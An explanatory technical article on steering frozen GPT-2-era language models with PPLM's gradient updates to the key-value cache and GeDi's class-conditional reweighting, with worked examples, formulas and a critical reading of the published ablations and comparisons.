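# Steering a frozen language model with PPLM, GeDi and contrastive prefixes: how the methods work and what their comparisons show

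## What it means to steer a language model without retraining it

Controlled text generation is the task of making a language model write text with a chosen property, or attribute, such as a positive tone, a given topic or an absence of abuse. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides this task into two requirements: the text must meet the condition, and it must stay fluent, helpful and varied. Some methods steer the model by changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Others keep the model frozen, which means they leave its weights unchanged, and intervene while it is writing.

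Three ways of steering a frozen model appeared between 2019 and 2022. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which follows the gradients of a classifier. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reweighted the possible next words with a small class-conditional language model, which predicts text given a label placed in front of it. *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2022) used trained vectors placed before the text.

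Nearly all the published figures for these methods come from GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. The relevant sizes are medium, with 345 million parameters (individual weights); large, with 774 million; and XL, with 1.5 billion. PPLM and contrastive prefixes steered the medium model, and GeDi used a medium-sized helper to steer XL. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters, some 270 times as many as GPT-2 XL. The GPT-2 results therefore describe models of GPT-2's period.

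### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The result is the next-token distribution. Generation consists of picking one token from that distribution, adding it to the text and running the model again. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the steps:

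p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network of stacked layers in which later tokens draw on earlier ones. At each layer every token yields two vectors, a key and a value. When the model processes a new token, it compares that token with the stored keys and mixes in the corresponding values, giving more weight to those whose keys match well. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so software keeps them instead of computing them again. This store is the key-value cache. Dathathri and colleagues write it as Hₜ and summarise one step of generation as

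oₜ₊₁, Hₜ₊₁ = LM(xₜ, Hₜ)

where xₜ is the newest token and oₜ₊₁ is the output vector behind the next scores. Everything before the newest token affects the future only through the cache. A change to the cache can therefore redirect all the text that follows while every weight stays as it was.

A decoding method is the rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which suits a question with one answer. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of asking a model for the capital of Australia. A well-trained model puts the most probability on Canberra but leaves some on Sydney, Melbourne and other cities, so sampling at random from these probabilities can give a wrong answer even though the right one is the most probable.

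In open-ended writing, the most probable text is often bad. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 large continue a story about unicorns using beam search, which tracks several likely continuations and returns the best-scoring one. The output fell into a loop on the name of a Mexican university, partly because each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable. Drawing tokens at random from the full distribution produced incoherent text instead. Each unlikely token has a tiny probability, but there are tens of thousands of them, and together they come up too often.

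The remedy is to sample from a shortened list of tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the list is longer when more continuations are plausible. A separate setting, temperature, divides the scores before the softmax, so low values sharpen the distribution and high values flatten it.

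The choice of decoding method affects any comparison of steering methods. Dathathri and colleagues sampled from the top 10 tokens with PPLM, whereas Krause and colleagues decoded greedily with GeDi and penalized tokens already used. Differences between the two systems' outputs are therefore partly due to decoding.

### The aim as a product of two probabilities

An ordinary language model supplies p(x), the probability of a text. Steering aims at p(x|a), the probability of the text given that it has attribute a. Bayes' rule connects them:

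p(x|a) ∝ p(x) p(a|x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products must be divided by their total to make the probabilities sum to one. The factor p(x) comes from the base model, the frozen model that writes the text. The factor p(a|x) comes from an attribute model, a classifier or word list that scores how likely a text is to have the attribute. Dathathri and colleagues took this two-part approach from earlier work on generating images. The base model takes a lot of compute to train but needs training only once, and anyone can then swap in an attribute model that takes little compute.

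Suppose the text so far is "The film was", the desired attribute is positive sentiment, and only three words can follow. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| Next word | Base model, p(x) | Attribute model, p(a\|x) | Product | Rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| dull | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| superb | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.44 |

The probability of "dull" falls almost to zero and that of "superb" more than doubles, but greedy decoding would still pick "long", so the product alone would not change the output. A common response is weighted decoding, which raises the attribute score to a chosen power before multiplying. With a power of 2, the three probabilities become 0.33, 0.01 and 0.66, and greedy decoding picks "superb". Like every steering method in some form, weighted decoding makes the choice depend less on what the base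 model predicts will fit the sentence, and at high powers that prediction has almost no effect.

The real problem is harder than the one in the table for two reasons. First, GPT-2 has 50,257 candidate tokens at each step, and an ordinary classifier would have to read the text once with each candidate added. Second, the attribute belongs to the finished text, but the model picks one token at a time, and a word such as "not" has little sentiment until its sentence is complete.

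### Three places to push

A frozen model can be steered in three places: its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while reading), its output probabilities, and whatever is placed before the text.

At every step, PPLM changes the model's activations by shifting the cached keys and values of the existing text in a direction that raises the attribute score. GeDi changes the output probabilities but not the base model's internal computation. A contrastive prefix is a set of trained vectors placed in the key-value cache before the prompt.

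The idea behind prefixes comes from *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), which observed that context already steers a model. For example, "Obama" becomes far more probable as the next word when "Barack" comes before it. In principle, a written instruction could steer a model to perform a whole task, but in Li and Liang's preliminary trials GPT-2 failed to follow such instructions, and only the much larger GPT-3 succeeded. They therefore trained the context directly, as vectors that need not correspond to real words.

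PPLM and prefixes both steer the model through its cache. PPLM computes a new change to the cache for each token, while a prefix is fixed before generation begins.

Surveys classify the methods differently. Wang and colleagues group prefix-tuning with prompting, since both put something in front of the text. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) puts a system with trained prefixes under model fine-tuning, PPLM under modification of the token distribution, and GeDi among the hybrids, because its helper model needs fine-tuning. The disagreement is mostly about whether to classify a method by what has to be trained or by where it acts during generation.

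### The costly predecessors: CTRL and reinforcement learning

The direct way to model p(x|a) is to train a language model on it. Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce Research did this with CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model they trained from scratch. They put a control code, a label such as "Horror" or "Reviews", at the start of each training sequence. Given the words "A knife", the trained model continues with a scream and a spider under "Horror", and with a four-star product review under "Reviews". Training took about two weeks, using 140 GB of text and 256 cores of Google's specialised AI chips.

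The codes came from the structure of the training data, mainly from where each text had been published. Users could combine codes, but controlling an attribute that matched none of them required further training of a very large model. Krause and colleagues add that codes are poorly suited to avoiding unwanted text, such as toxic language, because each code specifies a kind of text to imitate.

Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning starts from an existing model instead. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did this with OpenAI's 774-million-parameter GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. People read four continuations of a passage and picked the best, for instance the most "positive and happy". A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. The researchers then adjusted GPT-2's weights to increase the predicted reward minus a penalty for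 drifting away from the original model. For sentiment, they used 5,000 human comparisons and two million generated continuations, and judges preferred the tuned model's text to the original's in 88 per cent of cases.

The mathematics is close to the Bayes product. The ideal result of this training gives each continuation y of a prompt x a probability proportional to

ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where ρ is the original model, r the reward and β the weight of the drift penalty. That is again a base model multiplied by a score, with a small β playing the part of a high power in weighted decoding. The same trade appears too: in experiments with a smaller GPT-2, models that moved further from the original earned more reward and wrote less natural text.

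Reinforcement learning builds one attribute, at one strength, into the model's weights, whereas steering leaves the weights unchanged. Each additional attribute requires a new reward, a new training run and, as Li and Liang stress for fine-tuning in general, another full stored copy of the model. When Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with a GPT-2 tuned in this way for positivity, they could use the tuned model only for the positive half of their sentiment test, because it came without a counterpart tuned for negativity.

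### How researchers measure success

Control strength is the share of generated texts that a person or a classifier labels as having the wanted attribute. Human and classifier labels can differ widely. In the PPLM sentiment experiments, human annotators found the target sentiment in 19.3 per cent of the texts from unsteered GPT-2 medium, while a classifier trained on film reviews found it in 52.2 per cent. A likely reason is that the annotators could answer "neither", while a two-way classifier must label neutral text as positive or negative, so even an unsteered model scores about 50 per cent. A score of 60 per cent would therefore be a large improvement over the unsteered model by the human labels but a small one by the classifier's. Classifiers also differ among themselves, so Lorandi and Belz average the results of three.

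Perplexity is the standard automatic stand-in for fluency. It expresses how surprising a text is to a scoring language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × ln p(text) )

where N is the length of the text in tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually read lower values as more fluent, with two reservations. The number depends on the scoring model: Dathathri and colleagues used the original GPT, and Qian and colleagues used GPT-2 large, so figures from the two papers do not belong on one scale. And very low perplexity is a warning sign. Holtzman and colleagues argue that good text should have a perplexity close to that of human writing, because text well below that level tends to repeat itself.

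Lorandi and Belz prefer a variant called the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), for which higher is better. It takes the log-probability of a sentence, subtracts the log-probability its words would have based on their general frequency alone, and divides the difference by the sentence's length, so rare words don't count against a well-formed sentence. Some studies also ask people to judge fluency, as in PPLM, where annotators rated it from 1 to 5.

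Distinct-n measures the diversity of generated text and goes back to *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015). It is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) divided by the number of words generated. The text "good good good film" has two different words out of four, so its distinct-1 is 0.5. The score falls as the sample grows because common words recur, so a fair comparison requires samples of similar size.

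These scores need to be read together. A system that repeats a few stock phrases can score well with a classifier and have low perplexity because of that repetition, and only the diversity score reveals the problem. In the topic tests by Lorandi and Belz, CTRL had the best perplexity and SLOR, but only 8.5 per cent of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with at least 59 per cent for every other system.

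With its strength set to zero, PPLM is just GPT-2. Raising the strength usually increases control and reduces fluency. Each setting gives one pair of control and fluency values, called an operating point, and a published score describes a method only at the operating point chosen for the evaluation.

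## PPLM: following a classifier's gradients

PPLM uses a classifier to steer a frozen language model as it writes. At each token, it calculates which small change to the model's internal state would raise the classifier's score, makes that change, and then picks the token. Another way to get text about politics, for example, is to generate passages until the classifier accepts one. *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), Uber's plain-language article on PPLM, explains that this is impractical because the model can write about so many other things that the wait for a political passage could be exponentially long.

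The calculation uses gradients. For each adjustable number in a calculation, a gradient gives the rate at which the result would change if that number increased slightly. In ordinary training, software computes gradients with respect to a network's weights and uses them to update the weights. PPLM keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the keys and values in the cache.

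### One generation step

Suppose the text so far ends with token xₜ and the cache is Hₜ. PPLM chooses the next token as follows.

1. In a forward pass, the base model processes xₜ with the cache Hₜ and produces its ordinary next-token distribution, p.
2. The attribute model computes log p(a|x), the log-probability of the wanted attribute.
3. In a backward pass, software traces that score back through the attribute model and the base model. The result is the gradient g of the score with respect to ΔHₜ, a change to the cache that starts at zero.
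4. PPLM adds a scaled copy of the gradient to ΔHₜ.
5. It repeats the scoring, the backward pass and the update, usually 3 to 10 times in all.
6. In a new forward pass, the base model processes xₜ with the changed cache Hₜ + ΔHₜ and produces a modified distribution, p′.
7. PPLM blends p′ with p and samples the next token from the ten most probable candidates.

The update in the fourth step is

ΔHₜ ← ΔHₜ + α × g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | Hₜ + ΔHₜ)

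Here α is the step size, the main control over strength, and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, which PPLM computes separately for each layer. The exponent γ determines how much the gradient's length affects the size of the update. With γ = 1, the setting for sentiment, the division cancels the length, so every update moves each layer's cache by exactly α. Ten updates with a step size of 0.03 can therefore move a layer's cache by at most 0.3.

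For topics, Dathathri and colleagues used γ = 1.5 and normalised the gradient by the largest gradient length so far rather than the current one. A text can be on topic without having a topical word at every position, and this normalisation makes the updates smaller where such a word is unlikely.

The changed cache carries over to the next token, so the effect builds up. In topic control, PPLM changes only the entries for the five most recent tokens, which takes less computation and produced more fluent passages. In sentiment control, it changes the entries for the whole text. In both cases, the repeated passes make PPLM slower than ordinary generation.

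PPLM is inspired by the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which samples from a distribution by taking gradient steps. That algorithm adds random noise to each step and sometimes rejects a step, which together make its samples follow the target distribution in the long run. PPLM's update does neither, so the text it produces only approximately follows the Bayes product p(x) p(a|x) that motivates the method.

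### Keeping the text fluent

Raising the attribute score without restraint ruins the text. Uber gives "great great great great great" as an example of what optimising for positivity alone can produce. A classifier learns from ordinary sentences, and its scores mean little for text unlike anything in its training data. Gradient steps can therefore lead to states that score very well but produce nonsense. Image classifiers have the same weakness and can give a confident label to a calculated pattern that looks like noise to a person.

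PPLM has two guards against this. One is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(p′ ‖ p) = Σ p′(w) × ln( p′(w) / p(w) )

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree and becomes large when p′ gives high probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the unmodified model. PPLM subtracts this quantity, multiplied by a weight of 0.01, from the attribute score before taking the gradient, so the penalty affects the direction in which the cache moves.

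The other guard applies at the moment of sampling. PPLM draws the token from a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions:

final probability of w ∝ p′(w)^δ × p(w)^(1−δ)

The exponent δ, which the paper writes γ_gm, worked well between 0.8 and 0.95. Setting it to 1 gives the modified distribution, and setting it to 0 gives GPT-2's original one. As an invented example, suppose the updates raise a topical word's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 and lower a natural continuation's from 0.2 to 0.1. The topical word is then 5 times as likely as the natural continuation in the modified distribution, but only about 2.5 times as likely with δ = 0.9 and about 1.3 times with δ = 0.8. A small change in δ therefore makes a large difference for words to which GPT-2 assigns a low probability.

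The safeguards fail when the step size is too large. Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards science from the prompt "The potato" at nine step sizes. At 0.0001, the model described the vegetable normally. At 0.01, it mentioned researchers at Johns Hopkins University and genetically engineered crops. At 0.05, it wrote one normal sentence and then repeated the word "experiment", and at 0.1 the repetition began within the first sentence. At 0.03, some samples collapsed and others did not. Stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens kept samples readable that had otherwise collapsed.

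The settings for the main experiments were as follows.

| Setting | Topic (bag of words) | Sentiment (classifier) |
|---|---|---|
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Updates per token | 3 | 10 |
| Exponent γ on gradient length | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Weight of KL penalty | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Geometric-mean exponent δ | 0.9 (0.8 for religion) | 0.95 |
| Part of cache changed | latest 5 tokens | whole text |

The published settings are not safe to reuse, even with the group's own public code. In the code's instructions, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues warn that the main version uses a different copy of GPT-2 and a different classifier from the paper's. The best settings for that version differ from the published ones by roughly a factor of five, so anyone who runs it with the published settings as a baseline is comparing their new method against a badly tuned PPLM.

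Tuning is also difficult because the usual measures of quality conflict. *PPLM Revisited* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) tested 400 random combinations of four settings on 31 pairings of prompt and word list. Higher values of all four, including the step size, went with lower perplexity, but a smaller step size and a smaller geometric-mean exponent gave more varied text. The lower perplexity probably comes from stronger steering making the text more repetitive rather than more fluent.

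### Word lists as attribute models

The simplest attribute model is a bag of words, a list of words that belong to a topic. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that the base model gives those words as the next token:

log p(a|x) = log( p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(wₖ) )

Steering with a word list needs no training. Dathathri and colleagues used lists for seven topics: science, the military, law, computers, space, politics and religion. The space list has only 18 words, among them "planet", "orbit" and "astronaut".

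The formula gives the probability that the next word is on the list, not the probability that the text is about space. It can still steer the topic because changing the cache alters the probabilities of many words, including related words that are not on the list. In a science sample that began "The issue focused", "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first word from the list. Directly scaling up the listed words' probabilities cannot raise the probability of an unlisted word at the same step.

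Some odd failures occur because the objective rewards words on a list rather than the topic itself. When Dathathri and colleagues steered "The pizza" towards space, GPT-2 wrote about a restaurant's seating space and repeated the word until the sentence stopped making sense. The text met the objective because "space" is on the list, but it had nothing to do with astronomy.

The sum inside the logarithm causes another weakness. Each word contributes to the gradient in proportion to its share of the total, so a word that is already common dominates the rest. The ICLR Blog Track researchers tested this with the words "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance", and most of the output was about sport. When they weighted the probabilities in the sum, giving rarer words larger weights, the text moved towards technical subjects.

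They also used the 1,000 most common English words as a bag, hoping to make GPT-2 write more simply. PPLM raised the share of words from that list from 61 to 79 per cent, but readability hardly changed. One standard index improved slightly and another got slightly worse.

The prompt often mattered more than the list. Without a prompt, a bag of 50 machine-learning terms gave loosely technical text, whereas a prompt about training a model on a dataset gave text about machine learning even without steering. When the same researchers ran the original demonstration of "The potato" with the military list, only one of three texts contained a military word. After tuning, all three did, but the military content had no real connection to potatoes. These tests were small and the researchers judged them by looking at examples, but the results suggest that the more striking published samples depended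 on careful settings and some selection.

### Classifiers as attribute models

Sentiment is hard to capture in a word list, so Dathathri and colleagues trained a classifier for it on film reviews. The classifier averages GPT-2's output vectors over all the tokens in the text and passes the average through a single layer. For each class, that layer has one weight for each of the vector's 1,024 entries, plus a constant. There are five classes, from very negative to very positive, so the classifier has only about 5,000 parameters. It can be this small because GPT-2's vectors already contain much of the information about meaning.

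Such a classifier is harder to steer with than a bag of words. The bag's score is computed directly from the next-token probabilities, which change smoothly when the cache changes. The classifier needs vectors from existing text, and the next token hasn't been chosen yet. Sampling a token and scoring it would not provide a gradient, because a slight change to the cache shifts the probabilities slightly, but the sampled token either stays the same or changes to a different one.

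PPLM gets around this with a soft estimate of the next token. It averages the embeddings (the model's input vectors) of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighting each by its probability in the modified distribution p′. If "superb" has a probability of 0.6 and "dull" 0.4, the model receives 0.6 times the embedding of "superb" plus 0.4 times that of "dull". The base model processes this average as if it were a real token's embedding, and the classifier scores the existing text together with the resulting output vector. Every step from the cache to the score is now smooth, so PPLM can compute the gradient back to the cache and find which changes would make positive words more likely.

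The estimate is biased because the network's output for a blend of two words is not the average of its outputs for each. Dathathri and colleagues accepted the bias because two alternatives that work with discrete samples, REINFORCE and the Gumbel-softmax trick, would have slowed convergence. They also chose not to search for the single highest-scoring token, because that would have reduced variety.

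PPLM evaluates only one token ahead, so it can make "superb" more likely than "dull", but it cannot steer the model through an opening complaint towards praise at the end of the sentence.

PPLM can use any attribute model whose score is differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly enough to have a gradient. Reversing the gradient's sign steers text away from an attribute, and the researchers used a toxicity classifier this way. Several models can be combined, each with its own strength, although Uber acknowledges that coherence suffers. One sample steered towards winter, politics, kitchens and positive sentiment began with Vladimir Putin signing a law on oil companies and then turned into praise for frozen food.

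### What the gradients contribute

An attribute model can also rank finished texts. In the full PPLM procedure, the system generates ten steered texts, discards the repetitive ones using distinct-n scores, and keeps those the attribute model scores highest. This selection step is a limited version of generating texts until a classifier accepts one, and it also works without gradients. A good result from the full procedure could therefore come from the steering, the selection or both.

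Dathathri and colleagues separated the two with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to measure what each contributes. It had four variants:

- B: unchanged GPT-2 medium, sampled once
- BR: unchanged GPT-2 medium, with filtering and ranking
- BC: gradient updates, sampled once
- BCR: gradient updates, with filtering and ranking

For topic control, each variant generated 420 texts, three for every combination of seven topics and 20 prompts. For sentiment control, each generated 90 texts from 15 prompts, half meant to be very positive and half very negative. Annotators saw texts from two variants side by side, in random order and without knowing which variant produced which. They chose the text that better matched the attribute, or answered "both" or "neither". Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Annotators rated fluency separately, from 1 to 5.

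| Variant | Topic match (%) | Fluency, topic | Sentiment accuracy (%) | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (unchanged) | 11.1 | 3.60 | 19.3 | 3.54 |
| BR (ranking only) | 15.8 | 3.68 | 41.5 | 3.65 |
| BC (gradients only) | 46.9 | 3.39 | 39.6 | 2.79 |
| BCR (both) | 51.7 | 3.52 | 73.7 | 3.29 |

Gradients raised the topic match by about 36 points, while ranking added about five, with or without the gradients. The topic test put ranking at some disadvantage, because the researchers kept the best three of every ten texts, whereas for sentiment they kept only the best one.

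The detailed results appear to contain an error. The seven published topic scores for gradients alone average 33.8 per cent, not 46.9. Two of them, 4.7 for space and 5.8 for computers, are lower than the scores for unchanged GPT-2 and look like misprints. Even 33.8 per cent is more than double the result for ranking alone.

For sentiment, unlike topic, gradients alone did no better than picking the best of ten ordinary GPT-2 texts, and they lowered fluency by three-quarters of a point. Reaching the headline accuracy of 73.7 per cent required both gradients and picking the best text. Dathathri and colleagues concluded from the topic results that shifting the model's internal state works better than reweighting its output, but their sentiment results do not support so general a claim.

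The breakdown by attribute shows where the gradients helped. It includes a third classifier, for "clickbait" writing in the style of attention-seeking headlines.

| Target | B (%) | BR (%) | BC (%) | BCR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 34.8 | 54.8 | 37.8 | 72.6 |
| Positive sentiment | 3.7 | 28.1 | 41.5 | 74.8 |
| Clickbait | 36.3 | 48.9 | 33.3 | 60.7 |

Gradients alone made a large difference only for positive sentiment, which GPT-2 rarely produced from these prompts. They had almost no effect on negative sentiment and clickbait, which unchanged GPT-2 produced about a third of the time. For positive sentiment, ranking was already close to its ceiling at 28.1 per cent, because it can only select from the texts generated. If each text has a 3.7 per cent chance of being positive, a batch of ten contains at least one positive text only about 31 per cent of the time.

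Yet adding gradients to ranking improved all three results, probably because steering makes the output more uneven, with some texts strongly on target and others broken. A single sample may be either kind, but filtering and ranking discard the broken ones. Consistent with this, selection raised the fluency score of the steered sentiment texts from 2.79 to 3.29.

### Comparisons with other systems

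Dathathri and colleagues then compared the full procedure, BCR, with CTRL, weighted decoding and the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues had tuned with reinforcement learning. Annotators again judged texts in pairs. All these figures date from 2019, and the PPLM results come from GPT-2 medium.

| Opponent | Task | Opponent (%) | PPLM in the same pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Topic | 50.0 | 56.0 |
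| CTRL | Sentiment | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| Weighted decoding | Topic | 35.7 | 47.8 |
| Weighted decoding | Sentiment | 18.9 | 61.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Positive sentiment | 13.3 | 84.4 |

PPLM's score varies with the method it is compared with. On sentiment, it was 73.7 per cent in the ablation and 61.1 per cent in the comparison with weighted decoding, although the PPLM texts came from the same experiment. The annotators' judgement of a text evidently depended on what they saw next to it, so only the two figures in the same row are directly comparable.

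PPLM and CTRL scored about the same. The topic comparison covered 100 CTRL texts, because only five of the seven topics had a matching control code. CTRL scored 100 per cent on religion, where its code was "Christianity", and between 25 and 50 per cent on the other four. The sentiment comparison had only 30 CTRL texts, so the gap between 76.7 and 70.0 per cent is only two texts. CTRL has more than four times as many parameters as GPT-2 medium, so a similar score is a good result for PPLM. But each PPLM text was the best of ten attempts, while each CTRL text was a single attempt. Without this selection step, PPLM's sentiment accuracy in the ablation was 39.6 per cent, far below CTRL's score.

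A classifier trained on film reviews found the right sentiment in 96.6 per cent of CTRL's texts and 78.8 per cent of PPLM's. The human raters' figure for CTRL was 20 points lower. CTRL produced its sentiment texts under the control code "Reviews" with a rating of one or five, so its texts probably resembled the reviews the classifier was trained on. The measured gap between two systems can therefore depend heavily on how closely each one's style matches the classifier's training data.

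The disagreement is even larger for the reinforcement-learning baseline. The classifier labelled 77.8 per cent of its texts positive, while the annotators accepted 13.3 per cent. (The paper's detailed results give the annotators' figure as 26.7 per cent, without explaining the difference.) The comparison was unfair because Ziegler and colleagues had rewarded their model for happy continuations of passages, whereas the PPLM test gave it openings of a few words, such as "The lake", and compared the results with texts that PPLM had steered towards "very positive". The baseline's perplexity was 217, against about 47 for PPLM, which suggests that the test conditions differed from those of its training. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well reinforcement learning can control sentiment.

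Weighted decoding was also a weak baseline, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix. For topics, they multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11 and sampled from the top five tokens. This scored higher than PPLM did in the ablation on law (63.3 against 40.6 per cent) and the military (33.3 against 27.2), but lower on the other five topics. For sentiment, they multiplied each token's probability by the classifier's score without raising that score to a higher power. The classifier averages over the whole text, so one extra word barely changes its output. Annotators' ratings gave this method a score of 18.9 per cent, about the same as unchanged GPT-2 in the ablation.

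In *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) viewed weighted decoding more favourably. They described its results as promising, though stronger control tends to make the text incoherent and repetitive. PPLM's sentiment test didn't show this trade-off because it tried weighted decoding only at a strength too low to have any visible effect.

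## GeDi: reweighting each next word with a small class-conditional model

GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", is a form of weighted decoding that gets its attribute scores from a class-conditional language model. Krause and colleagues at Salesforce Research made this model by fine-tuning GPT-2 medium on labelled text. Two passes of the model score the whole vocabulary, so GeDi avoids running a classifier once for every possible next token.

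### Classifying every next word at once

CTRL is a class-conditional model that writes the text itself, whereas GeDi uses such a model to classify. In their plain-language article on the method, Krause and colleagues give the example "It was amazing, I loved it!". With the positive label in front, the model's average loss on this sentence is 2.4 per token, and with the negative label it is 2.9. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so the sentence is more likely under the positive label. Bayes' rule turns that comparison into a class probability:

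P(a|x) = p(x|a) / ( p(x|a) + p(x|ā) )

Here a is the wanted label and ā is its opposite. The formula assumes that both labels are equally common, which holds for GeDi because the helper's training data contain equal numbers of examples with each label.

During generation, the helper reads the text so far under both labels. Each reading yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If v is a candidate for the next token, the probability of the extended text is

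p(text + v | a) = p(text | a) × p(v | text, a)

The first factor on the right is a running product that GeDi keeps from earlier steps. The second is an entry in the list the helper has just produced. Repeating the calculation under ā gives the other term needed for Bayes' rule. The rest is arithmetic on lists of 50,257 numbers, which takes little time compared with a pass through a transformer. An ordinary classifier built on the same network would need 50,257 passes to fill the same list, about 25,000 times as many as GeDi needs.

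Comparing the helper's probabilities under both labels also removes its bias toward the subject matter of its training data. Krause and colleagues illustrate this with the words "The party was" and a helper trained on film reviews. After the positive label, the helper gives "amazing" a probability of 0.09 and "awful" 0.01, and after the negative label it gives the reverse. It gives "cinematic" 0.20 under both labels, more than any other word in the example, because film reviewers use the word whether or not they liked the film. If the helper generated the text itself, it would tend to write film reviews, but the comparison doesn't favor "cinematic" because its probability is the same under both labels.

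The class probability given by Bayes' rule depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. For "amazing" the ratio is 9 to 1, which gives a class probability of 0.9. For "cinematic" it is 1 to 1, which gives 0.5, the same as for a neutral word such as "okay". A word therefore affects the steering only if it is more likely under one label than the other. If favourable reviews named actors more often than hostile ones, for example, actors' names would count as positive words.

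### From class probabilities to a choice of word

GeDi combines the class probabilities with the base model's predictions by weighted decoding:

new probability of v ∝ p(v | text) × P(a | text + v)^ω

The exponent ω sets the strength of the steering. The table below continues the example, using the helper's probabilities from the paper and invented ones for the base model. For simplicity, the next word is the only evidence about the label.

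| Next word | Helper, positive label | Helper, negative label | Class probability | Base model | Result at ω = 1 | Result at ω = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.9999 |
| awful | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.03 | below 0.0001 |
| cinematic | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | below 0.0001 |
| okay | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.0001 |

At ω = 1, the plain Bayes product, "amazing" nearly doubles in probability, but greedy decoding still picks "okay". At ω = 20, the class probability overrides the base model almost completely. "Cinematic" stays improbable at both settings because the base model gives this odd description of a party a low probability and the helper's class probability for it is neutral.

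Longer texts need a correction. The class probability is based on a product over all the tokens so far, so small differences accumulate. With a difference in loss of 0.5 per token, as in the article's example, a text of eight tokens has a 98 per cent probability of being positive. After 100 tokens the probability differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻²², and no single next word can change it noticeably. Krause and colleagues found that the helper gave all candidates a probability of 0 or 1 late in a text, which was no use for choosing between them. They therefore take the t-th root of each product, where t is the current length of the sequence:

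P(a|x) = p(x|a)^(1/t) / ( p(x|a)^(1/t) + p(x|ā)^(1/t) )

This amounts to comparing the average loss per token. The example sentence then has a class probability of 0.62, as would a longer text with the same average difference.

Finally, GeDi filters the candidates. It ranks them by class probability, keeps them from the top down until they hold at least a share 1 − ρ of the reweighted distribution, and sets the probability of the rest to zero. For sentiment, ρ = 0.7, so the kept tokens must hold at least 30 per cent of the reweighted probability. In the example at ω = 20, "amazing" alone reaches that share, so the filter removes the other three words, which together had 90 per cent of the base model's probability. The usual decoding method, greedy or top-p, then picks from the remaining tokens.

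The published settings are far from the plain Bayes product. Krause and colleagues used ω = 30 for sentiment and 150 for topics, with ρ = 0.8 for topics. (Their appendix also gives ω = 20 for sentiment, in an experiment that removed parts of the method.)

### How quickly the weighting fades

Dividing by the length has a consequence that Krause and colleagues do not discuss but that follows from their formulas. For each token so far, take the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the wanted label divided by its probability under the opposite one. If S is the sum of these logarithms, the class probability is

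P = 1 / (1 + exp(−S/t))

Weighted decoding adds ω × ln P to the base model's log-probability for a candidate. The candidate's own log-ratio is one term in S. If that term rises by a small amount d, then ω × ln P rises by

d × ω(1 − P)/t

The weighting therefore acts like multiplying the candidate's probability by its likelihood ratio raised to the power ω(1 − P)/t. This approximation is close when the candidates' ratios are similar and rough when they are far apart. The power shrinks as the text gets longer and as it becomes more clearly positive.

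The next table shows the effect at ω = 30 when the earlier tokens favour neither label. Its last column compares a word twice as likely under the wanted label with one equally likely under both.

| Position of the token, t | Power on the likelihood ratio | Advantage of the favoured word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5,600 times |
| 5 | 3 | 7.4 times |
| 20 | 0.75 | 1.7 times |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.1 times |

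The weighting is therefore strongest in the first few tokens and has little effect after a few dozen. In the four-word example at ω = 20, "amazing" has a probability of 0.94 as the fourth token and only 0.17 as the fortieth, again with neutral words before it.

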